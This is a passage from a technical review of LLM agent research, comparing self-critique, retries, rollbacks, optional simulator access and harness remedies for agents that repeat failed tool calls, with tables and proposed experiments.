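These results also show how much the formula can overestimate scores. It predicts 54%, 93%, almost 100% and 46% for 15 attempts, based on the one-attempt scores. The actual figures were 28%, 40%, 68% and 9%, presumably because GPT-4 had almost no chance of solving some problems however often it tried.

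Blocksworld is an exception to the general conclusion and deserves more attention. GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when told the first error in its plan, against 60% when told only that the plan was wrong and 68% with 15 re-asks. The 19-point gain over re-asking is more than three standard errors. First-error feedback is also the closest in the experiment to an observed next state, because it identifies an action that cannot run and the condition that does not hold at that point in the plan. With the same kind of feedback in Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved only 8%. True information about the state seems to have helped considerably, but only where GPT-4 could use it to plan.

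### Models that can check their own plans

By late 2024, self-critique could improve plans substantially. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) tested the October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5% with self-critique, and to 89.3% when the model took five votes on each plan. With a perfect checker in place of the model's own judgement, accuracy was 91.5%. In the same experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5%, and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%.

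Much of this gain depended on making the model work out next states for itself. The critique prompt included instructions to take each action in turn, check its preconditions and write down the resulting state. On 1,000 harder problems, this raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. A vaguer prompt to verify the plan by reasoning about it raised accuracy only from 56.1% to 57.5%. But the detailed prompt also led to more attempts, with 6,100 calls in total compared with 3,400 for the vaguer one, because the loop stopped as soon as the model approved a plan. The main results compare self-critique with a single attempt and with a perfect checker, so they don't show how accurate the model would have been if it had used the same number of calls to write fresh plans.

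None of these is a reasoning model. Reasoning models appear to be even better critics, though the evidence is limited. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) had models look for faulty or missing steps in household plans. OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of them, and 93% of the steps it flagged were real errors. DeepSeek-R1 found 68% and raised no false alarms. The contrast with GPT-4, which approved 84% of wrong plans, is large, although that figure is for whole plans and so isn't directly comparable.

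The better a model is at recognising its own bad drafts, the more it should gain from a second call that contains no new information. Recent models are better at this than GPT-4 was, so comparing one call with two is even less informative about the effect of showing them the next state.

Work on mathematics has not settled whether reasoning models do better by revising or by starting again. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent answers beat successive ones on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, especially for Qwen3 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt "Please re-answer" also worked better than a request to find and fix problems in the previous answer. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that successive answers beat independent ones at equal compute for GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2.

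In those two comparisons, the models received no outside information. *ReAPO* (2026) added only a minimal amount, telling Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small 2025 model, when its answer was wrong. With a very small budget of responses, independent attempts did slightly better than these informed retries. With a large budget, the informed retries matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts using about 1.7 times fewer responses. SimRollout makes one revision per step, so its budget is at the small end of this range.

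### Feedback against an equal number of retries

Several experiments from 2026 give every condition the same number of attempts and vary only the feedback. Of these, *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) has the setup closest to an agent with a resettable simulator. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 2024 model, wrote programs for a simulated robot arm to lift or stack cubes. After a failure, the harness reset the scene and allowed up to five retries, stopping at the first success.

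Fresh programs written without feedback recovered 68.3% of 252 failures. On the same failures, recovery rose to 85.3% when the harness added an instruction chosen to fit the failure, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. Instructions taken from other runs and meant for a different kind of failure recovered 86.1%, and so did a single fixed instruction for each task. The 17-point gain evidently came from general advice about the task, though without the mismatched instructions it would have looked like a benefit of knowing what went wrong.

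Plain retrying in this experiment closely matched the formula. In a separate set of 700 scenes, the model succeeded on 19.3% of first attempts. The formula gives a 72.4% success rate within six attempts, and the observed rate was 73.1%. The close match may be partly luck, since the retry prompt differed slightly from the first one, but the result shows how much an agent can raise its success rate with only resets and a reliable success signal.

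Feedback can help much more when it includes something the model can act on. In Ray and Goyal (2026), *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, two 2024 models wrote short plans for 50 text games, with at most four calls per game. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28% of the games when the harness returned only an error message, and 36% when it also quoted the rejected command. Adding a list of commands the game would accept at that point raised this to 72%. Llama-3.1-8B solved 16%, 18% and 58% under the same three conditions. With only the error message, raising the limit from four calls to eight solved no additional games in a subset of 15.

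Text games often return such a list, as in Yu and colleagues' household tasks. Ray and Goyal's result is therefore fairly direct evidence that the contents of a true state can help beyond what the extra calls contribute, at least for models that otherwise guess at commands.

However, showing the model its failed draft may do harm, and part of the benefit of true feedback may come from undoing that harm. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, gave code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters four more attempts at problems on which eight earlier attempts had failed. Of 290 problem-model pairs, fresh attempts solved 26. Judging from the differences İşcan reports, attempts that started from a failed program solved only 8. Adding generic advice raised this to 11, and adding the true results of the failed tests raised it to 26. The test results helped clearly more than generic advice,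 but they only brought the models back to the success rate of fresh attempts. SimRollout's second prompt also contains the draft. If the draft anchors the model in the same way, the true states could be helping by offsetting harm that the procedure itself caused.

This pattern may not hold for larger models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair with error messages matched or beat five independent attempts on a set of programming problems for three of four models. The exception was a model with eight billion parameters. However, the repair attempts were sampled with no randomness and the independent ones with a lot, which may have affected the result. In software test generation, *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) found that results with detailed feedback and with a placebo that gave only coarse progress signals differed by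 at most half a point, for both a Qwen2.5 and a Qwen3.5 model.

Retrying also remains a strong baseline for agents built on newer models. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave three models six attempts at each of 100 tasks on a simulated shopping site. With no memory of earlier failures, GPT-5.4 nano completed 39%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 45% and GLM-4.7-FlashX 50%. With Reflexion's written notes, the rates were 55%, 51% and 46% respectively, so the notes helped two models and may have hurt the third.

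Bai and colleagues also reran Reflexion on the 134 ALFWorld games with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. After six attempts, the model had solved 76.1% of the games with its own notes on failed runs and 74.6% without them. Of the games solved under only one condition, 15 were solved with notes and 13 by plain retrying. The benefit was much smaller than Shinn and colleagues' original comparison suggested. A model's own account of a failed run is a less reliable source than a simulator.

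### Restoring failed runs in PIVOT

The studies above restart the whole task. *PIVOT* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead restored failed runs to the point where they went wrong, as groundwork for a training method. It defined the pivot step as the first action after which the agent can no longer reach the goal in the remaining steps. In Sokoban, a solver can find this step exactly. The agent was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 2025 model that reads both images and text, with no training on the tasks.

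The harness restored each failed run to the state just before the pivot step, and the model played on from there once, with no hint, a hint it had written itself, or a hint from the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. Both kinds of hint came with a label for the type of failure, such as running out of time. As a timing control, the harness also restored the runs one step later, after the fatal action. The figures are the percentages of failed runs that earned a higher return the second time.

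| Task | Failed runs | No hint | Own hint | Larger model's hint | No hint, one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 1,165 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 1,378 | 18.2 | 16.8 | 19.5 | 8.1 |
| Navigation in a 3D house | 969 | 56.6 | 50.8 | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| PrimitiveSkill (moving objects with a robot arm) | 2,898 | 17.7 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 8.3 |
| SVG (reproducing a picture in code) | 1,727 | 22.4 | 22.8 | 24.3 | 16.2 |

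Zhou and colleagues conclude that rolling back to the right moment accounts for most of the recovery and that hints add little. The larger model's hints never added more than 1.9 points. Zhou and colleagues write that the model's own hints had an effect of less than 2.6 points, but in their published results those hints lowered the Navigation figure by 5.8 points.

The timing control supports the conclusion on Sokoban, FrozenLake and PrimitiveSkill, where restoring one step later removed more than half of the improvements. Restoring later made little difference on Navigation, where the pivot step comes from rules of thumb rather than a solver.

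However, a run can earn a higher return without reaching the goal. One step after the pivot in Sokoban or FrozenLake, the goal is out of reach by definition, so the runs behind the 0.9% and 8.1% cannot have succeeded. They must have raised their return in some minor way, such as by incurring fewer penalties. Some of the improvements from the pivot step itself may be equally minor.

Another attempt also adds very little when p is low, as the Sokoban figure of 3.3% shows. The model restarted from a position from which it could still win, and it almost never did better. If a run failed because time ran out, its pivot step is the point at which the agent had almost no moves to spare, so the second attempt has to be nearly perfect.

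The weak effect of hints doesn't imply that next states would help as little. A hint is advice that a model writes after looking back over a failed run, for example to avoid needless turns. It may be wrong, and the agent receives it before choosing a new action. An observed next state is the actual result of a drafted action, which the agent sees after drafting it. In a house, it can also reveal an object that no hint-writer has seen. PIVOT measures how much a second attempt helps after a rollback, with or without advice, but it has no condition in which the agent drafts a new action, sees the resulting state and then chooses again.

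### A comparison that would settle the matter

A direct test of SimRollout would keep the model, the games, and the number of calls and rollbacks the same, and change only the states in the second prompt. The harness would always rehearse the draft and roll back before the second call. The second prompt would include the true next states, no next states, or mismatched states in the same format and of about the same length.

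| Result | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|
| All three conditions score the same, and better than a single call | The second attempt |
| True states score better than both absent and mismatched states | The information in the next state |
| True and mismatched states score the same, and better than absent states | General reminders about how the game works |
| True and absent states score the same, and better than mismatched states | The second attempt, with false states doing harm |

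The experiment needs a condition in which the model revises without being shown a next state, because mismatched states can mislead it. With only true and mismatched states, harm from the mismatched ones would look like a benefit from the true ones. Another condition, in which the model writes a second action without seeing its draft, would show whether the draft itself causes the kind of harm that İşcan found.

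In ALFWorld, the mismatched states should come from another game in a similar room, because a state from the same game can reveal where an object is. For example, the model might draft "open drawer 1" and be shown the inside of drawer 2. In Sokoban, a board from another level would be obviously wrong, so it is better to show the result of a different plan on the same board. The harness should also record every draft and final action, so that correction and error-introduction rates can be calculated as well as success rates.

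On Sokoban, the experiment would need to be larger than the original. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point difference between two conditions, it would need about 3,000 levels per condition, which is feasible because a program can generate them. On ALFWorld, detecting a 13.5-point difference would require about 210 games per condition. If the second call alone explained half of that gain, the experiment would need about 840 games per condition, though playing the same games in every condition would reduce that number.

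## What models do when consulting an exact simulator is optional

SimRollout simulates every draft, even when simulation isn't needed. A harness could instead offer the simulator as a tool, which would avoid many calls if the model used it only when looking ahead was worthwhile. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models this choice in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, and most did somewhat worse than they did without a simulator.

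### Acting or simulating

At each turn, the agent returns an action and chooses whether to run it in the real environment E or a simulator W. Running it in E changes the real state. If the agent chooses W, the harness runs the action in the simulator and adds the resulting state to the agent's history, leaving the real environment unchanged. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or has used L turns.

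Suppose the agent crossing the grid in FrozenLake suspects there is a hole to its right. It can simulate moving right, see that it would fall in, and then move down in the actual game.

Qian and colleagues call W a world model, but for the agent tasks it is an exact simulator. The harness clones the current state of the environment and runs the action in the clone. They chose an exact simulator so that inaccurate predictions could not explain a poor result.

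In their pseudocode, a simulation uses up one of the L turns, just as a real move does. Each simulation also starts from the current real state, so an agent that simulates "left" and then "down" sees where each move would take it from its present square, but not where the two would take it in sequence. SimRollout's simulations, by contrast, use no turns and cover a whole plan.

The experiment had three modes, set by the system prompt. In the hidden mode, the prompt didn't tell the agent that the simulator existed. In the optional mode, the prompt described the simulator and let the agent decide whether to use it. In the forced mode, the prompt told the agent to simulate actions before running them.

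The four agent tasks were FrozenLake, Sokoban, Navigation and PrimitiveSkill, all of which PIVOT also used. The nine models, all of which can read images, were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o from 2024, and GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL from 2025. Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost.

### Success and usage rates

The success rates below are averages over the four tasks. The last column gives the share of games in which the agent simulated at least once, so a high figure doesn't mean it simulated at every step.

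| Model | Simulator hidden | Simulator optional | Change in points | Games with a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | −5 | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | −4 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | +2 | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | +1 | 20.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | −4 | 66.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | −8 | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 0 | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | −6 | 53.2% |
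| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | −4 | 22.1% |

Six of the nine averages fell. The abstract reports a loss of "up to 5%", but some fell by more. Llama-4-Maverick lost 8 points, or more than a fifth of its successes, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost 6. The largest loss on a single task was 16 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on FrozenLake.

The abstract also mentions usage rates below 1%, but those come from a separate set of visual questions. No model's overall usage rate on the agent tasks was that low.

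The averages hide a difference between the tasks. The published usage rates are all whole fractions of 64, 300, 256 or 64, depending on the task, which suggests that these are the numbers of games. The averages also match a pooling of all 684 games, so Navigation and PrimitiveSkill make up 81% of each one. Giving every model equal weight within each task leads to a different picture:

| Task | Games | Models that improved | Models that got worse | Mean change in points |
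|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 64 | 4 | 4 | +0.2 |
| Sokoban | 64 | 4 | 2 | +1.0 |
| Navigation | 300 | 0 | 8 | −3.2 |
| PrimitiveSkill | 256 | 2 | 7 | −4.7 |

Almost all of the harm from optional simulator access occurred in the two tasks with 3D scenes or a robot arm. On the two grid games, access made no difference on average. These results therefore don't show that access to an exact simulator makes agents worse in general, but they don't suggest that it helps much either.

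GPT-5 is the most interesting exception. Its score rose from 77% to 89% on FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban. Its average over the four tasks rose by 1 point, but would have risen by 4.5 if the tasks had counted equally. The FrozenLake gain is about eight games out of 64, which could be due to chance, and GPT-5 ran a simulation in only 13 of those 64 games. For simulation to explain the whole gain, it would have had to turn a loss into a win in about eight of those 13.

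Chance could also explain several of the losses. If the two modes are treated as independent samples of 684 games, an average has to change by about 5 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Llama-4-Maverick's loss is well above that threshold, those of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-32B are borderline, and the others are below it. The mean change across all nine models, a loss of 3 points, is harder to attribute to chance.

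The drop in wins, if real, may come from the longer prompt rather than the simulations. The optional mode adds a description of the tool and worked demonstrations to the prompt in every game. GPT-4o won about 25 fewer games with access to the simulator, but it ran simulations in only 124 of the 684 games. The simulations may have prevented wins in about a fifth of those 124 games, or the longer prompt may have prevented wins in some of the others. Testing the model with the tool described but switched off would distinguish these explanations.

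Scores on the visual questions changed even when a model made little or no use of the simulator. These were multiple-choice questions about spatial relations in pictures, and the simulator was Wan2.1, a video model that can draw the requested scene incorrectly. No average changed by more than a point. GPT-5 never called the video model, yet its accuracy on each of the four question sets rose or fell by a point. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got about ten more questions right on SAT, a set of 150 questions, although it called the video model on only seven.

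### Whether larger models are more reluctant

Qian and colleagues write that reluctance to simulate "increases with model scale or capability". The GPT pairs fit this on average. GPT-4o simulated in fewer games than GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 in far fewer than GPT-5-mini. But GPT-4o simulated more often than GPT-4o-mini on FrozenLake and Navigation, and its lower average is due to PrimitiveSkill and Sokoban.

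In the other model families, usage doesn't consistently fall as size increases. Among the Qwen models, it rose from 6.6% at 7 billion parameters to 53.2% at 32 billion, then fell to 22.1% at 72 billion. Qian and colleagues treat the smallest model as an exception to the trend, but that leaves only two Qwen models as evidence for it. Llama-4-Maverick, the larger of the two Llama models, used the simulator in nearly every game, while Scout used it in two-thirds. Usage doesn't consistently fall with capability either, since both GPT-5 models used the simulator more than their GPT-4o counterparts.

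The word "reluctance" also implies that the models should have simulated more, which is doubtful when Llama-4-Maverick, the heaviest user, lost the most. It is reasonable for a model to decline a tool it can't use well, even if it does so for the wrong reasons. Qian and colleagues suggest that larger models are overconfident, but we can't tell overconfidence from good judgement by a usage rate. We would need to know in which games a simulation would have changed the outcome.

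### Forcing the agent to simulate

Qian and colleagues found that agents performed worse when forced to request simulations than when access was optional, and worse in both cases than in the hidden mode. This suggests that failing to ask for simulations is not the agents' only problem.

Qian and colleagues write on their project page that performance fell "for every model and every task". Their paper claims only that the average across models fell on every task, so some individual models may have improved. The project page also gives 5% as the worst loss under forced use, which is hard to reconcile with Llama-4-Maverick's 8-point loss when use was optional.

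The forced-mode results show that reluctance to simulate is not the whole problem. They do not show that seeing a true next state harms an agent's judgement, because simulations use up turns in the pseudocode. With a limit of L turns, an agent that simulates k times has L − k real moves left. If it simulates once before each real move, it has only L/2, so it cannot complete a task that needs more than half the turns, however well it reads the results. Unless the harness raised the limit to compensate, some of the loss comes from having fewer real moves.

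### More calls and more failures

Games with more simulator calls ended in failure more often. Qian and colleagues interpret repeated calls as a sign that the agent is still confused and is asking again instead of planning from what it has already seen. That interpretation is sensible, and it could hold even if the calls didn't cause the failures.

Hard games are one reason that simulating more and losing more could go together. An agent that can't find a way across the grid will do both, and taking the simulator away wouldn't help it. *World Models Meet Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model trained to call a simulator selectively. The model called it on 42.5% of examples. It made several attempts when it rejected earlier simulations or found them unclear, and those examples were harder and had lower accuracy.

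Failed games would also contain more simulator calls because they last longer, even if each call were harmless. A successful game stops at the goal, perhaps after six turns, while a failed one often continues to the turn limit. Dividing the number of calls by the number of turns would remove most of this effect. To show that calls cause failures, an experiment would have to assign the number of calls at random and give every agent the same number of real moves.

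### What to simulate, how to read it and when to act

Qian and colleagues sorted cases into eight categories, with help from GPT-4o, to find out why simulation helped or hurt. They then grouped the failures by where the agent went wrong.

An agent can choose the wrong thing to simulate. It may check a move whose result is obvious, skip the one that matters, or test only its favoured option. Qian and colleagues observed that agents mostly used the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made. This is dangerous with the video model, because a vague request can produce a plausible picture of the wrong answer. An exact simulator can't make that error, but it can still falsely reassure the agent, since most bad moves in Sokoban lead to a board that looks normal.

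The agent can also misread the result. The abstract puts the misuse of simulated outcomes at approximately 15%. Misreading was one of several problems on the agent tasks, but on the visual questions it was one of the two main problems, along with general confusion. That difference makes sense because the visual questions used the video model, whose pictures were sometimes flawed.

On the agent tasks, agents most often had trouble after consulting the simulator, when they had to act on what they had seen. They got stuck in loops or kept replanning without making progress. When simulation helped, it was mainly by improving the plan or the agent's understanding of the current state, so agents could use the information in at least some games.

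These categories usefully describe what went wrong but are weak evidence of what caused it. GPT-4o labelled the transcripts afterwards, presumably with the outcome visible, and was also one of the nine models under test. An agent that loops after a simulation might have looped without one. Checking this would require replaying the game from the same point without the simulated state.

### Why SimRollout's agents gained

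Both studies tested GPT-4o. It gained 3.6 points on Sokoban and 13.5 on ALFWorld with SimRollout, but with an optional simulator it lost 4 points on average and stayed at 2% on Sokoban. Neither study isolates the reason for this difference, and the studies differ in many ways, so the explanations below are all hypotheses.

GPT-4o simulated in only three of the 64 Sokoban games, so optional access could hardly have helped it there. SimRollout's harness simulated at every step. This difference in who decides when to simulate probably explains why GPT-4o's Sokoban score didn't change, but it can't explain the losses in the forced mode, where, as in SimRollout, the agent had no choice.

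How the harness presents the choice may also matter. In *When and How Much to Imagine*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from SimRollout's, gave the 2025 model InternVL3-14B a simulator that draws a scene from new viewpoints. The model answered 59.3% of spatial questions correctly alone and 66.7% when the harness always called the simulator, about 12 times per question. When the harness first asked the model, as a separate question, whether the picture it had was enough, and took a majority vote of five answers, accuracy was 68.0% with 0.64 calls per question. The experiment shows that a model can make fair decisions about when to simulate if the harness asks it directly, but it does not replicate Qian and colleagues' work, because this simulator is fallible and the task is answering questions.

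The two setups differ in whether the harness asks for a revision. Yu and colleagues follow every SimRollout rehearsal with a call to revise the draft. In Qian and colleagues' protocol, an agent that looks ahead gets its next turn, in which it may act, simulate something else or repeat the same simulation. It can put off acting until the turns run out, whereas SimRollout's agent has to make a real move after each rehearsal. Since loops were a leading failure on the agent tasks, this difference seems to me the most likely explanation after the turn limit.

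**How the outcome enters the prompt.** SimRollout's second prompt labels the states as ground truth. The pseudocode then drops those states from the prompt, keeping only any details the model included in its revised response. Qian and colleagues' harness instead keeps simulated and real outcomes in one growing history. If an agent in Navigation simulates a left turn, its history then contains a view from a position it never took, and a few turns later it might treat that view as real. This would be consistent with the concentration of losses in the 3D tasks. Qian and colleagues also found that agents often discounted what the simulator returned. The term "world model" may contribute to this, since it gives a model some reason to expect mistakes.

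SimRollout's test used text, whereas Qian and colleagues chose tasks that require the agent to interpret images. No model solved more than 6% of their Sokoban levels without the simulator. GPT-4o solved 38% of Yu and colleagues' levels in text. The levels may differ in difficulty, but an agent that can't locate the box in an image won't learn much from an image of the next state.

Agents that work from images may still benefit from a simulator. On a virtual Android phone, where the agent saw only screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 19.5% of tasks with ReAct prompting and 34.4% with ReSim, Yu and colleagues' search procedure, which uses more compute. At each step, ReSim had the same model try up to 16 options, looking one action ahead, and GPT-4o judged the results and combined them into a decision. The agent never had to decide when to look ahead or how to rank the outcomes. GPT-4o contributed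 some ability of its own, though it completed only 5.1% of the tasks alone.

SimRollout let its agents rehearse whole plans without using up turns, which may also have given them an advantage. To see the blocked push from the earlier Sokoban example, an agent in Qian and colleagues' protocol would have had to make the first two moves for real and then use another of its limited turns on the simulation.

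The turn limit would be the easiest of these to test. Rerunning the forced mode with a limit on real moves but not on simulations would show how much of the loss comes from turns used on simulation. If most of the loss disappeared, the case that agents can't use foresight would be much weaker.

### How far the result carries over to newer models

The newest model in the study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. *Agentic World Modeling*, an April 2026 survey, cites the study as a caution against assuming that agents will benefit from having a simulator, and lists when to simulate and how to use the result as open problems. It also describes MCP-Cosmos, a 2026 system in which agents simulate tool calls and refine their plans before running them. MCP-Cosmos improved the success rate of tool calls on more than twenty tasks, so simulating and refining can help when the harness builds both steps into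 the procedure.

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average when they could choose whether to consult the simulator. Their gains were 1 and 2 points, well within the noise, and GPT-5 still lost 3 points on Navigation. On their project page, Qian and colleagues suggest that using foresight well requires frontier-level reasoning. If so, models from late 2026 should benefit more, but gains this small are weak evidence for that explanation.

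## Why a model may repeat an action it has just seen fail

The agents in Qian and colleagues' study often consulted the simulator, saw the outcome and then got stuck in a loop. Other agents get stuck in loops too. *DeLoop* (2026), a paper on training agents to break out of loops, notes that OpenHands, a program for running coding agents, treats an agent as stuck once it has repeated an action and got an identical result four times in a row. An exact simulator can't prevent this by itself, because the model still has to use the true next state to choose a better action.

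### Four abilities behind a successful revision

To correct a wrong draft, a model has to:

1. notice that the next state isn't what the draft was supposed to achieve;
2. find the action that caused the problem;
3. write a different action;
4. make the different action a better one.

The Sokoban draft "left, down, right" from earlier requires all four. To notice the blocked push, the model had to see that two successive boards were identical. The last move failed, but the model had to change the first, because the box has to go down before it goes right. A model could work all of this out in its reasoning and still write "left" again, or it could write "right", which is different but useless because there is a wall at (2,3).

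The correction rate is then roughly the product of four probabilities, each conditional on success at the earlier steps. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it corrects about 41% of its wrong drafts. The product slightly underestimates the rate, because a model can also choose the right action by luck without noticing anything wrong.

Detecting, locating and correcting an error are separate abilities, and each can fail while the others work. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures them separately. GPT-4 failed to detect errors when it approved most of its own wrong Blocksworld plans. Locating the faulty step is hard enough that *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) calls it an unresolved problem and tests its own method only on errors that have already been located.

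Telling a model about a failure means it doesn't have to notice the failure itself, but it can still respond badly. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a harness intervened when it predicted that an agent would fail, either with a visible warning or silently. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, did better without the warning, while GLM-4.7 did worse. A third model, MiniMax-M2.1, did substantially worse when the warnings were more detailed.

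A model may also change its output without improving it. In *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026), a model refined a paper's abstract until the text had almost stopped changing, then received feedback. On the study's scale of how far the text moved, it moved 0.54 after relevant feedback, 0.43 after feedback meant for something else and 0.26 after generic feedback. Movement in a useful direction was about 0.09 with relevant feedback and close to zero with the other two. A harness that only checked whether the text had changed would have rated the mismatched feedback almost as highly as the relevant feedback.

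Writing a different action can be surprisingly hard for small models, even though it looks like the easiest of the four, since almost any other action will do.

### Corrective gain

When a tool call fails, a typical harness adds the call and its error message to the prompt and asks the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this makes the model less likely to write the same call again. Let π(a | C) be the probability that a model writes action a after the context C, and let o_fail be the error message. The corrective gain is

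G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o_fail)

The gain is the log-probability of the failed action before the harness records the failure, minus its log-probability afterwards. A positive gain means the record has made repetition less likely, as intended. The logarithms are natural, so the gain is measured in nats. A change of 1 nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7.

Gumaan tested six models from 2024 or 2025, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, messages and a calendar. Gumaan made each failing call by breaking a correct one, for example by dropping an argument or misspelling a tool's name, so every model faced the same failures rather than its own mistakes.

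The gain was negative for all six models, and each model had a negative gain on at least 90% of the test cases. The average was −17.4 nats per call, or about −1.03 nats per token. A change of 17.4 nats multiplies a probability by about 35 million, which is possible only because the exact wording of the broken call was extremely unlikely beforehand.

Two other measures are easier to interpret. Gumaan added up the probabilities of the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share of that total rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Gumaan also tested greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The models produced exactly the failed call in 0% of cases before the failure and 19% after it. The zero is unsurprising, since the models had not written the failed calls themselves.

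### Copying and meaning

Recording a failure puts the text of the call into the prompt, where the model can copy it, and also marks the call as failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral observation, o_neutral, which acknowledges the call without revealing whether it worked.

copying term = log π(a | C, a, o_neutral) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C, a, o_fail) − log π(a | C, a, o_neutral)

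The two terms sum to −G. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the presence of the call raised its log-probability by 9.9 nats, and the error message raised it by another 4.0, so the gain G was −13.9.

| Model | Corrective gain | Copying term | Meaning term | Repeat probability, before and after | Exact repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14, 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12, 0.75 | 41% |
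| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01, 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01, 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01, 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05, 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | −17.4 | 14.5 | 2.8 | 0.06, 0.54 | 19% |

(The terms for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B don't quite add up, presumably because not every case was scored under every condition.)

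Copying accounts for 83% of the average effect. The remaining 17% also makes the failed action more likely, perhaps because an error message has to name the tool and the argument again. Almost all the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, so the 19% average reflects that family more than small models in general.

Copying also makes the correct call more likely, because the correct call shares most of its text with the failed one. But the correct call's log-probability rose by only 4.3 nats, 13.1 nats less than the failed call's.

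Gumaan repeated the test on three of the models, using short Python programs that each contained one deliberate error. The feedback was the interpreter's real output. The effect per token was again about one nat. This time the meaning term was slightly negative, so the error messages discouraged repetition a little, but the copying term was typically about 60 times as large.

Gumaan concludes that the problem is in the harness, not in the models' grasp of error messages. The evidence that the harness contributes is good, but it doesn't rule out a problem in the models too. If a model understood an error message and acted on it, the meaning term would be large and negative, and could outweigh the copying, but in the office tasks it was positive. Gumaan also replaced the error message with a report that the same call had succeeded, and only SmolLM2-135M was measurably less likely to repeat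 the call after a failure than after a success. These models seem to copy heavily and also make little use of the information that a call has failed.

Variations in the wording support this reading. Shortening the error message to a category name or adding a hint that named the right argument made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call again inside the error message, as many programs do, raised the call's log-probability by 0.7 nats. A second identical failure raised it by 3.3 nats, so an agent that has already repeated a failed call is more likely to repeat it again.

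### Four remedies

If copying is the main cause, a harness should do better by withholding the failed call from the model than by explaining the failure more clearly. Gumaan compared four remedies.

When the harness replaced the failed call with a description of the error, such as a wrongly formatted argument to the calendar tool, 76% of the negative gain disappeared. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call, not from describing the error.

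The harness can instead ban the exact text of the failed call. It blocks only the last token of that text, and only when the model has already written everything before it. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which usually begins the same way.

An instruction not to repeat a failed call changed the model's log-probability of repeating it by 0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero.

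Finally, it can delete the failed attempt and let the model try again from a clean prompt, as *Why Retrying Fails* recommends.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. "Exact repeats" is the share of failed calls that were identical to an earlier failed call in the same run.

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Exact repeats | Runs ending in a loop |
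|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also told the model not to repeat it | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Described the failure without the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Quoted the call and banned the string | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Described the failure and banned the string | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed attempt led to by far the most repetition. Deletion restores the exact prompt that produced the failed call. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt always produces the same call, which fails again, and the harness deletes it again. If the first of six calls works and the other five are the same failed call, four of the five failures count as repeats, or 80%. The observed rate was therefore about as high as it could be.

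This result depends on greedy decoding. With some randomness, the model can produce a different answer from a clean prompt, and İşcan's code models solved more problems from a clean prompt than when they could see a failed program. Deleting the failed attempt is therefore a reasonable remedy when the harness samples with enough randomness, but otherwise it is close to the worst option. A rollback has the same weakness if the harness restores the prompt along with the environment.

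The ban reduced repetition most reliably, but the model solved no more tasks with it. In one run without the ban, the model made a faulty call to write a file five times in a row. With the ban, it kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, which made each call new but no better.

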